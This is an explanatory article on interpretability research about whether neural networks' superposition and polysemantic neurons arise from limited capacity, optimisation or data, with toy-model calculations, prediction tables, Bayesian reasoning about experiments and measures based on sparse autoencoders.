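# How to tell whether a network's learned structure comes from limited capacity, from optimisation or from data

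## Three kinds of explanation for what a network learns

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The layer's individual outputs are its neurons. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on example data. Nobody decides in advance what each neuron will represent, but researchers find a lot of order in trained networks. For example, they find many properties of the input packed into few dimensions, neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and runs of adjacent layers that compute almost the same thing. Such order is called learned structure, which means any measurable regularity in a trained network's weights or in its activations (the values its neurons take on a particular input).

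It is usually harder to establish why a network learned a particular structure than to show that the structure exists. The network may have been too small to do the task any other way. It may have had room for a different solution, but the training procedure happened to lead to this one. Or the structure may copy something in the data. All three explanations can fit the same trained network, so inspecting that network isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers have to change the size, the training or the data and see what happens to the structure.

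### One neuron, two features

Suppose a layer has m neurons and the network's task depends on n properties of the input, where n is larger than m. Each property is sparse, meaning that most inputs lack it. After training, a researcher finds a neuron that fires for two unrelated properties. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest mention of such neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. A year later, Olah and colleagues helped to make the idea popular with the example of a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

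The properties in this case are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. Most work on the subject models a feature as a direction in activation space. The layer's m activations form a vector, and the further that vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. There is less agreement on what counts as a single feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered several definitions and worked with one that defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for studying causes, because it assumes from the start that a larger network would separate properties that a smaller one represents together. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, instead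 define features as units of representation that do not decompose into simpler independent factors, which leaves the effect of size open.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic, whatever the reason, and a neuron that responds to one is monosemantic. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. Superposition can make neurons polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two neurons each respond to one feature and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions rather than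 the neurons, and also require that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

### Why sparse features can share

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is small enough to show how the sharing comes about. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so S sets the sparsity. A matrix W compresses the n numbers into m, giving h = Wx, and the transpose of the same matrix expands them again:

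x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of offsets called biases. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

If n exceeds m, the columns cannot all be at right angles. Whenever Wᵢ and Wⱼ overlap, an active feature i adds xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) to the readout for feature j. This is interference. Without the ReLU it always costs more than the additional features are worth, and the best linear model keeps the m most important features and drops the others. The ReLU changes the sums. For inputs on which exactly one feature is active, at full strength, the loss becomes

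Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get their own directions. The second sum is the interference, which vanishes wherever the overlap between directions is negative, or positive but small enough for a negative bias to cancel it. The remaining error is on inputs where several features are active together, which sparsity makes rare.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently on with probability p and otherwise off. The network uses W = [1, −1] to store h = x₁ − x₂, then reads the features back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). The readout is exact unless both features are on, when h is zero and both look absent. This gives an expected total error of 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and always guesses zero for the other. At p = 0.05, the errors are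 0.005 and 0.05. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half (or below one third, if the single-feature network guesses the missing feature's average instead of zero). The nonlinearity is essential here because the best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

Such arrangements emerge during training without being built in. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense data, the model represented the two most important features at right angles and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

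Strictly speaking, that model has no hidden neurons, because rotating h and adjusting W to match gives an identical model. Applying a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, h = ReLU(Wx), makes the individual coordinates special, so it makes sense to ask what each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues ran this version with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At activation rates between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, each of the three most important features had its own neuron, and the next three shared two neurons. At rates of 0.05 to 0.08, all five neurons were polysemantic. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss, so these results describe near-optimal solutions, which a single training run may not reach.

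### The explanations as counterfactuals

We can test an explanation of why the neuron responds to two features once we specify what change would have made it respond to only one.

- Capacity explanation: if the network had had more of a named resource, with the same data and the same training procedure, it would have represented the two features without mixing them in one neuron.
- Optimisation explanation: if the initialisation, optimiser, learning rate, regulariser (a term that penalises some kinds of solution) or stopping time had been different, a network of the same size trained on the same data would have reached a solution without the mixed neuron.
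- Data explanation: if the two features had had different frequencies or correlations in the training data, or if certain unusual examples had been missing, a network of the same size, trained in the same way, would have kept the features apart.

Limited capacity is the classic explanation, and it is still current. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes polysemanticity as something that may be an efficient code when dimensions are scarce, and not necessarily a failure of training. In support of the optimisation explanation, Lecomte shows in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random initialisation can place several features on one neuron even when there are ample neurons for all of them. Bereska and Gavves list training noise as another candidate of this kind, since noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons, can spread one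 feature over several neurons.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises an explanation based on the training data. Two concepts may trigger the same neuron in a language model because they share a written word, as a river bank and a savings bank do. The neuron may then be responding to the word form alone, which the researcher has counted as two concepts. If the training text spelled the two senses differently, the neuron would no longer appear to mix concepts, even with no change to the network or the training procedure.

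Capacity, optimisation and data are not the only possible causes. Researchers at Redwood Research, who replicated much of the toy-model work, found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different under different activation functions. A fair comparison therefore also holds the architecture fixed, except for the quantity being tested.

### What "capacity" can refer to

The capacity explanation names a specific resource because "capacity" can refer to several, and a network can be short of one while having plenty of another. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers discuss as "capacity" in the literature on superposition alone. Five resources matter most for explaining learned structure.

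- Dimensions are the independent directions that a layer offers. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) uses the word in this sense: each feature receives a share of a dimension, between 0 and 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.
- Neurons are the nonlinear units. In many layers there are as many neurons as dimensions, and "width" serves as the name for both, which is how the two get confused.
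- Parameters are the adjustable numbers, mostly weights. Their count can stay fixed while the number of neurons changes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Kong and colleagues, who split neurons into sparser ones at a constant number of nonzero parameters; measured polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose.
- Depth is the number of layers in sequence, and it limits what a network can compute as opposed to store. In a result of Adler and Shavit that Shi and colleagues review, a layer can represent d true-or-false features in a number of dimensions that grows only with log d. A network of fixed depth, with a fixed number of bits per parameter, needs a width of at least the order of √(d log d) if it is to be able to compute every member of certain families of d such features.
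- Size relative to the dataset is usually a ratio of parameters to training examples. A network can have a dimension for every feature and still be too small to fit every example.

A longer list of capacity limits would include numerical precision, because a layer with unlimited precision could in principle distinguish any number of messages. It would also include the number of operations a model performs, which Elhage and colleagues argue is the real constraint, rather than the number of neurons. They predicted less superposition in architectures that run only some of their neurons on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of that prediction. How much a network can hold in practice is a separate question, and one measure of it is bits stored per parameter.

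*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), shows why we must specify which resource is limited before we can judge whether a network lacked capacity. They projected 512 sparse features at random into 64 input dimensions and trained a layer of 1,024 neurons to recover them. The network had eight features for each input dimension but two neurons for each feature, so it did not lack neurons. Even so, some of the trained networks had many polysemantic neurons and others had few, at the same loss, depending on the learning rate. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another five had two.

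The scarcity of dimensions still affected what the networks learned. Even very monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions. When features were frequent enough that a typical input contained more than 64 active ones, polysemanticity rose regardless of the training procedure.

### How several explanations can hold at once

Suppose a layer has two dimensions for four equally important, independent features, and the features are sparse enough that opposite pairs are the best arrangement. Four features can form pairs in three ways, and by symmetry all three have the same loss. The shortage of dimensions explains why the features are paired, but the random initial weights and chance during training determine which pairing the network learns, because the data favours none of them. If the data is changed so that features 1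 and 2 never occur together, and neither do 3 and 4, then pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 no longer causes any error, so this pairing has the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on data like this and found that features which never co-occur tended to take opposite directions. Why a neuron responds to two features and why it responds to those two in particular can therefore have different answers, and people who disagree about the cause of polysemanticity may be answering different questions.

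Even the first question can have two correct answers. In the network with ten features and five neurons, having ten neurons would have removed the need for features to share them. Making the features more frequent also ended the sharing, even with five neurons, because the network then dropped the less important features instead of overlapping them. The sharing required both a shortage of neurons and sparse features, so neither alone was the real cause.

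Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much rotation, training noise and scarcity each contribute to polysemantic neurons in trained models outside the toy setting. Bereska and Gavves set out the same candidates, and much of the field has taken the capacity explanation as its working hypothesis. That seems a reasonable starting point, but the toy models show only that scarcity can produce such neurons.

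### What a wrong attribution costs

When some of a network's neurons respond to several features at once, the remedy researchers choose depends on what they think the cause is. Someone who blames a shortage of neurons will widen the layer. In the networks of Jermyn and colleagues, widening did increase the number of monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature. But every additional neuron requires more computation, and at 1,024 neurons a low learning rate still left many of them mixed. Changing the initial biases worked better. When they began training with biases of about −1, together with a small penalty that let the biases drift back until neurons began to fire, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with slightly lower loss and no added neurons. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative initial biases were not enough by themselves.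 Widening reduced the mixing even in a network that already had more neurons than features, so a successful widening does not prove that neurons were scarce.

The opposite mistake is to attribute structure to an accident of training when the shortage of dimensions forces it. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy model by penalising large hidden activations, but the loss went up because the penalty in effect deletes features below a certain importance. The resulting network has clean neurons but represents fewer features, so it would be wrong to treat it as a better-trained version of the same network.

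Misattribution can also lead researchers to look for features that don't exist. If a layer holds more features than dimensions, they have to search for a larger set of directions. Elhage and colleagues estimated that there are perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons, and expected the search to be a major engineering problem in large language models. If the features are at right angles to each other but rotated relative to the neurons, there are no more directions to find than dimensions. If two senses of a word share a neuron because they share a spelling, there may be no second feature to recover. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features so that they could one day say with confidence that a model has no mechanism for something like deliberate deception. A search that assumes the wrong cause could miss features or list ones that the network doesn't have.

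## What each explanation predicts under each change

To find out why features share neurons, a researcher can change the network's width, its training or its data, and compare the result with what each explanation predicts. This only helps if someone has worked out the predictions beforehand, in enough detail that they differ. "There will be less mixing" is usually too vague, because two or even all three explanations often predict it.

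The capacity explanation is the easiest to make precise. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource and works out how a network with the lowest possible loss would divide them among its features.

### Dividing a layer's dimensions among features

The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i and the sum runs over all n features, including i itself. If no other direction overlaps with Wᵢ, then Cᵢ = 1 and the feature has a dimension to itself. Any overlap makes the denominator larger and Cᵢ smaller. Two features of equal length that point in the same direction, or in opposite directions, get ½ each, and five features in a regular pentagon get 2/5 each. A feature that the network ignores has Wᵢ = 0, and its capacity counts as 0.

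The capacities add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. The overlaps of feature i with every feature (Wᵢ·W₁, Wᵢ·W₂ and so on) form a vector of n numbers, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between it and the i-th coordinate axis. All n vectors lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions, because W has m rows. The squared cosine between an axis and a vector in a subspace cannot exceed the squared length of the axis's projection onto that subspace. Over all the axes, those squared lengths sum to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, observed that toy models reach this limit when they train.

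Suppose that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss, and that every division of the capacity budget is achievable with some weight matrix. At the optimum, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so features that share dimensions (those with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1) must all have the same marginal loss reduction, −∂L/∂Cᵢ. Features with a full dimension have a marginal reduction at least as large as this common value, and ignored features have one no larger. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increment of capacity reduced the loss by more than the last, it would always be better to give one feature a full dimension and drop another.

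The paper's own model is simple enough to check by hand. The target is y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has m neurons, squares the output of each, and adds the squares and a bias. With the best bias, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here k is the kurtosis of the inputs, the average of xᵢ⁴, which grows as features become sparser. For an input that is nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed when nonzero, k = 1.8/p, so features active on one input in five have k = 9.

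Take one neuron and two such features, with importances 1 and 0.5. A network that represents only the more important feature has a loss of 8 × 0.5² = 2. The best network represents both, with squared lengths of 0.93 and 0.27 and capacities of 0.78 and 0.22, and its loss is 1.47. In this model the marginal loss reduction is 2‖Wᵢ‖⁴/Cᵢ², which is 2.88 for each feature, as the rule requires. If the second importance were 0.25 or lower, the best network would ignore that feature. It would also ignore it if both features were always active, because returns diminish only when k is above 3. With a second neuron, each feature gets a full dimension and the loss is zero.

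With three features of importance 1, the loss falls as the network widens, reaching zero at three neurons. With one neuron, each feature has a capacity of 1/3 and the loss is 8. With two, the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, each capacity is 2/3 and the loss is 2.67. With three, every capacity is 1, and adding a fourth neuron changes neither the capacities nor the loss.

We can summarise the sharing by the shortfall, the sum of 1 − Cᵢ over the features that the network represents. In the last example, it is 2 with one neuron, 1 with two, and 0 with three or four. Rotating all the directions together changes neither the shortfall nor the output of the squared model, so the capacity argument makes a prediction about individual neurons only if something else, such as a ReLU, favours aligning features with neurons.

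### The predictions side by side

The table gives the predicted effect on the shortfall when one factor changes and the others stay fixed. The capacity column assumes a shortage of dimensions. An asterisk marks a prediction that has the same direction as at least one other in its row.

| Change | Capacity | Optimisation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width | Falls*, though it may rise first in very narrow layers. Threshold: zero from m = n onwards. Holds once training has converged. | Falls*. Smooth decline with no break at m = n. Overlap begins near initialisation. | Falls*. Gradual fade, complete near m = n. Appears as the network learns the correlations. No change if the data never separates the two features. |
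| Longer training | No change*. Flat once the loss levels off. | Falls if training stopped too early, gradually or in a late drop. No change* if an early overlap costs no loss. | No change*. Flat once the network has learned the correlations. |
| More data, same number of steps | No change* if the features are the same, step up if the data adds features. Compare at the end of training. | No change*. Flat throughout. | No change* if the correlations are real. Smooth decline if they were accidents of a small sample. Compare at the end of training. |
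| Another optimiser, at equal loss | No change* in amount, but different features may share. Holds at every matched checkpoint. | Rises or falls. Shape depends on the setting. The difference opens early in training. | No change* in amount, and the same features share. Holds at every matched checkpoint. |

Every row has at least two explanations that agree on direction, so no single change tells all three apart by direction alone.

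### Why the width predictions look alike

If limited capacity causes the shortfall, the shortfall must be zero once the network has as many dimensions as features (m = n), but it can reach zero at a smaller width. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks represented some features and barely represented the rest, even though nothing distinguished the two groups. The number of represented features rose with width until the network represented all of them, at a critical width that grows roughly as Ē log(n/Ē), where Ē is the average number of active features. For these settings the formula gives about 265 dimensions, times a constant of order one.

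The number of represented features per dimension was always above one and peaked near the critical width. A researcher who compares only narrow networks could therefore see sharing increase with width and wrongly reject the capacity explanation. Guo and colleagues also found that the critical width is larger when some features are much more frequent than others, so it depends on the data as well. The loss fell slowly with width before the transition and roughly as 1/m after it, so it is also useful to check.

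The optimisation explanation predicts that the curve continues smoothly past m = n, where the number of neurons equals the number of features, because the chance collisions at initialisation that Lecomte describes, which training then strengthens, gradually become rarer in wider layers. Suppose each of 100 features ends up entirely on one randomly chosen neuron. The average shortfall is then 57 with 50 neurons, 37 with 100, 21 with 200 and 11 with 400. If the only problem is a shortage of dimensions, and the network represents all 100 features, the shortfalls are 50, 0, 0 and 0.

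The finding that wider networks are less polysemantic fits both explanations, because both predict a smaller shortfall at 100 neurons than at 50. The size of the shortfall is more informative, since the two predictions are close together at 50 neurons but far apart at 100. Beyond 100, the shortfall predicted by chance collisions keeps falling, while the one predicted by scarce neurons stays at zero. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong et al., 2025) illustrates the ambiguity. It reports that splitting neurons reduced interference, but its analysis implies fewer expected collisions even when the weights are divided at random. The reduction would therefore be expected whether neurons had been scarce or features had been colliding by chance.

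The data explanation has two versions. If two supposed features are really one, as with two senses of a word that the network recognises only by its spelling, extra width won't remove the overlap. If the features are distinct but correlated, the overlap can be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features' directions formed a circle that followed the correlations. Between six and ten, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

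This result also complicates the capacity column, because the allocation argument assumes that overlap is harmful. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap between correlated features can help to reconstruct them. In that case the shortfall includes both useful overlap and harmful interference. A structure that fades as width increases could therefore exist because capacity is limited but take its form from the data.

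### Longer training and more data

More training steps cannot add dimensions, so the capacity explanation predicts that the shortfall stays constant once training has reached the optimum for the network's width. Before then, the shortfall may rise because the network is still learning features that it will have to fit into those dimensions. Structure that reflects correlations in the data should also persist once the network has learned them.

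The optimisation explanation makes a less definite prediction. If the sharing arose because training stopped too early, more training should reduce it, though the reduction can come late. But if two features started on the same neuron and never occur on the same input, their overlap may not increase the loss. The loss then gives no gradient to separate them, and longer training leaves them where they are. Sharing that stays constant with more training is therefore weak evidence against the optimisation explanation, whereas a large fall in sharing after the loss had levelled off would be hard to reconcile with the other two explanations. However, the average loss can appear level while the network is still making small, steady improvements on rare features.

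More data means more examples from the same source, with the number of training steps unchanged. Training for the same number of passes over a larger dataset also increases the number of steps, so it combines two rows of the table. If the new examples contain the same features at the same rates, they should not ease or worsen a shortage of dimensions. If they introduce features that the smaller dataset lacked, the number of features n goes up and sharing should increase. A capacity explanation based on parameters per training example instead predicts the largest effects near the dataset size at which the network can just fit every example, where double descent appears.

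Chance collisions at initialisation don't depend on how many examples come later, so the optimisation explanation also predicts no change when data is added. The data explanation's prediction depends on whether the correlation is real. Prieto and colleagues point out that the learned arrangement reflects the correlations in the training sample, which may differ from those in new data. An accidental correlation in a small sample should fade smoothly as the sample grows, while a true one, such as that between months and their holidays, will remain. Adding data can therefore identify structure that comes from an accidental correlation, but typically all three explanations predict no change, so the experiment is uninformative.

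### Another optimiser

Optimisers have to be compared at equal loss, because a worse one may have learned fewer features. At equal loss, only the optimisation explanation predicts a different amount of sharing. Such a difference would look like the result from Jermyn and colleagues, in which changing the learning rate produced networks with different numbers of polysemantic neurons but the same loss.

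When network size and data stay the same, the capacity and data explanations both predict the same amount of sharing, but they differ on which features share. A shortage of dimensions forces some features to share but doesn't determine which ones, so different runs should produce different combinations. If correlations in the data determine the arrangement, runs should agree. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) measured this by training ten networks with different random seeds for each kind of input correlation. It took the angles between every pair of class directions in each network and correlated these angles across networks. The agreement was 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.25 to 0.47 with correlations within pairs of inputs, and 0.80 to 0.92 with correlations across all inputs. Each comparison kept the number of classes and the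 width the same.

That is good evidence that data can determine the partners in small networks. But these networks all had three times as many classes as dimensions, so it isn't evidence that data caused the sharing.

Changing the regulariser and the optimiser together confounds the test. Prieto and colleagues compressed a vocabulary of 10,000 words and found clusters of related words at 200 dimensions, much weaker clusters at 800, and clear clusters at 800 when they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step. Their explanation is that keeping d features apart and filtering out the interference requires a total squared weight of about d, while using the correlations to project onto m dimensions requires only m. Weight decay therefore favours the arrangement that follows the data. It also changes how much a network of a given width can hold, so a difference between runs with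 and without it could belong in any of the three columns.

### How strongly a result favours one explanation

A contrast is useful to the extent that the explanations assign different probabilities to its result. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

Multiplying the prior odds of A against B by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. If the ratio is near 1, the result barely changes the odds, however clear it was.

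With the 100 features, suppose we initially think the capacity explanation is four times as likely as chance collisions. We widen the layer from 50 neurons to 100 and record only that the shortfall fell. A fall was nearly certain under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at 4:1. We then widen the layer to 200 neurons and measure a shortfall of 21. Random placement gives a shortfall between 15 and 27 in about 95% of runs. The capacity explanation implies zero, but training is imperfect, so we allow a 5% chance of a shortfall in that range. The likelihood ratio is then 19 to 1 in favour of collisions, and the odds on the capacity explanation fall from 4:1 to 4:19, or from 80% to about 17%.

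The 5% is a guess, and changing it to 20% would bring the ratio below 5. Nor can we repeat the run with ten seeds and multiply the ten ratios together, because whatever made training imperfect in one run probably did so in all of them. A control that gives a better estimate of the 5% would usually be more useful than extra seeds. For instance, we could start a network at a known solution without overlap and check whether training keeps it there.

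Some popular evidence is also weak by this criterion, because it is probable whichever explanation is true. Dictionary learning searches a layer's activations for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding them does not establish superposition. Similarly, Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs which most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron.

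### Adjusting capacity after the result

A defender of the capacity explanation could attribute the shortfall of 21 at 200 neurons to an effective capacity of only 79, since 100 − 79 = 21, even though the layer has 200 dimensions. If the shortfall is 11 at 400 neurons, the same reasoning gives an effective capacity of 89. Some value of effective capacity fits any shortfall at any width, so the explanation rules nothing out if that value is chosen to match the result.

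Effective capacity is a legitimate idea, since networks often hold less than their architecture allows, but it is a mistake to choose its value from the result it is supposed to explain. The likelihood has to be averaged over every value that seemed possible beforehand. If the usable fraction of the 200 dimensions was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then a shortfall between 15 and 27 requires a fraction between 0.365 and 0.425, which has a probability of 6%. The strict version gave that shortfall a probability of 5%. The adjustable version therefore deserves hardly any more credit than the strict version, which failed, even though its value can be chosen afterwards to fit the result perfectly.

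A less obvious form of the same move is to change which resource is said to have been scarce. Shi and colleagues give seven meanings of "capacity". If neurons turn out to be abundant, a defender of the capacity explanation can say that input dimensions were scarce instead, then parameters, then numerical precision. Each of these might be correct, but each is a new explanation that needs its own test. Elhage and colleagues define a feature by what a sufficiently large network would do, so if a wider network still mixes two properties, the defender can also always reply that it was not yet sufficiently large.

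The optimisation and data explanations have the same weakness. A researcher can always try another optimiser, and a large enough dataset will contain some correlation that matches the structure.

An adjusted explanation can still be tested by what it predicts for a case that wasn't used to adjust it. Suppose the layer with 200 neurons could use only 79 of its dimensions because training wastes a constant share of them, about 60%. A layer with 400 neurons should then have 158 usable dimensions, more than enough for 100 features, so the shortfall should be zero. If chance collisions cause the shortfall instead, it should be about 11. The researcher can record both predictions before training the wider network.

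## Measuring the structure to be explained

We could predict a shortfall of zero or of about 11 for the layer with 400 neurons because we knew all 100 features. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers use measures that require less information. Some of these favour one explanation before the experiment starts. Labelling every mixed neuron "superposition", for example, already implies that the network was short of dimensions. A measure's arithmetic can also favour one explanation, because anything divided by the number of neurons tends to fall when the layer gets wider, whatever the network has learned.

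A fair measure of mixing or overlap is defined without reference to a cause. It also keeps the same value when width, training or data changes but the structure does not, which is much harder to achieve.

### Directions of known features

In toy models, the researcher knows each feature's direction and can calculate overlaps directly, as with the capacities Cᵢ and the shortfall. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use a different geometric measure. It compares K learned directions, d₁ to d_K, with the true directions of the concepts, v₁ to vₙ:

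P = (1/K) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos²(dᵢ, vⱼ))

P is 0 when every learned direction lies along some concept, and ½ when each one lies midway between two perpendicular concepts. It was designed for directions that a separate tool extracts from a network, but we can apply it to neurons by treating each neuron's axis as a learned direction.

P and the shortfall can then give opposite results. If two perpendicular features are rotated by 45 degrees relative to two neurons, P is ½ and the shortfall is 0. If two features take opposite directions along a single neuron, P is 0, because the neuron's axis lines up with both, and the shortfall is 1. P measures how far the features are from lining up with neurons. Only the shortfall bears on whether the layer had enough dimensions, because it measures how much the features overlap with each other.

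Both measures depend on a correct list of features. If a researcher lists one feature twice under two names, the two entries have the same direction, so each gets a capacity of ½. The shortfall then rises from 0 to 1, although the network has not changed.

### Counting effective features

When the features are unknown, researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction in activation space. Training minimises ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x′ is the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' absolute values, so a larger λ tends to make z sparser.

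Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the latents into a count. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs s and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

pᵢ = Σₛ |zᵢₛ| / Σⱼ Σₛ |zⱼₛ|

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

ψ = F/N

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons that a layer would need to carry its features without interference. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 70% of the total and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by N, the number of neurons in the layer, gives ψ. In a layer with two neurons, ψ would be 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ above 1. Their interpretation assumes that latents correspond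 to real features and that each contributes independently.

To validate the count, they trained 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five neurons, at sparsities from 0.1% to 99.9%. The count calculated from the latents of a 40-latent autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the toy networks' weights. A simpler measure, the sum of squared weights divided by N, failed when applied to the autoencoder, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 when the expected range was 1 to 4. This measure also quadruples if every weight doubles, so weight decay could lower it without changing which features overlap.

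This is good evidence that F ranks networks correctly when sparsity varies at a fixed width. The main test used five neurons throughout, so it is much weaker evidence that F can compare a narrow layer with a wide one.

In another experiment, Bereska and colleagues did vary the width, by compressing the 45-dimensional activations of a transformer compiled from a short program for reversing a sequence. The network used about 12 effective features, so ψ rose from about 0.3 towards 1 as the number of dimensions fell to 12. Further compression reduced F and eventually made the network fail at the task, but ψ did not rise above 1. They suggest that the features were not sparse enough to share dimensions. Down to 12 dimensions, ψ rose because N fell while F stayed roughly the same, so it is best to report F and N separately.

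### From mixed neurons to superposition

The most direct way to measure polysemanticity is to choose a list of concepts, find which ones activate each neuron above some threshold, and count the neurons activated by at least two. This count does not establish superposition, because rotations and chance collisions can also produce such neurons.

Polysemanticity and superposition can move in opposite directions. Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout, which spreads features over several neurons, makes neurons more polysemantic. When Bereska and colleagues applied dropout to small networks, the number of effective features fell by up to half. They suggest that redundant copies of some features took up room that other features could have used. But accuracy also fell, so some of the networks may simply have learned less.

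Shi and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, the packing degree. For a given feature distribution, class of decoders and tolerance ε, they take the largest set of overlapping features for which a single decoder in that class recovers at least a share 1 − ε of each feature's variance. The packing degree κ is the size of this set divided by the number of dimensions. If κ is above 1, the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions, which is impossible for perpendicular features, however they are rotated.

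The result depends on which decoders are allowed. For the two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, each active on 5% of inputs, the ReLU decoder recovers 1 − 0.05/0.95, or about 94.7%, of each feature's variance. With a tolerance of 10%, κ is therefore 2, but with a tolerance of 5%, the decoder falls just short of the required 95%. A linear decoder recovers only half the variance, so κ for linear decoders is 0 at either tolerance. A poor result from a linear readout is thus weak evidence that a feature is missing.

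Features can also overlap when κ is 1 or less. The layer then had enough dimensions to keep the recovered features apart, so a shortage of dimensions is a less plausible explanation, provided the list of features is complete. A κ above 1 does not establish the cause either, because the same features might still overlap in a wider network.

The main difficulty is that the criterion requires known features, for which a dictionary of latents is not an adequate substitute. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the true directions. Another design recovered 99.9% of the true directions in the same setting. A researcher who counted latents would have credited each autoencoder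 with thousands of features.

### When two concepts share a word

To see how much a shared spelling, as in the two senses of "bank", affects measures of mixing, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different senses, taken from a corpus in which people had labelled the sense of each word. The researchers formed four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same sense | Different sense |
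|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the target word. They then calculated the lexical contribution ratio, where M is the average similarity for a kind of pair:

R_lex = [M(same word, different sense) − M(different word, same sense)] / [M(same word, same sense) − M(different word, different sense)]

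Suppose sharing a word adds *a* to the similarity and sharing a sense adds *b*. Then R_lex = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which is 0 when the two contribute equally and 1 when only the word matters. The word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R_lex)/2, so an R_lex of 0.45 means the word accounts for about 72%, not 45%.

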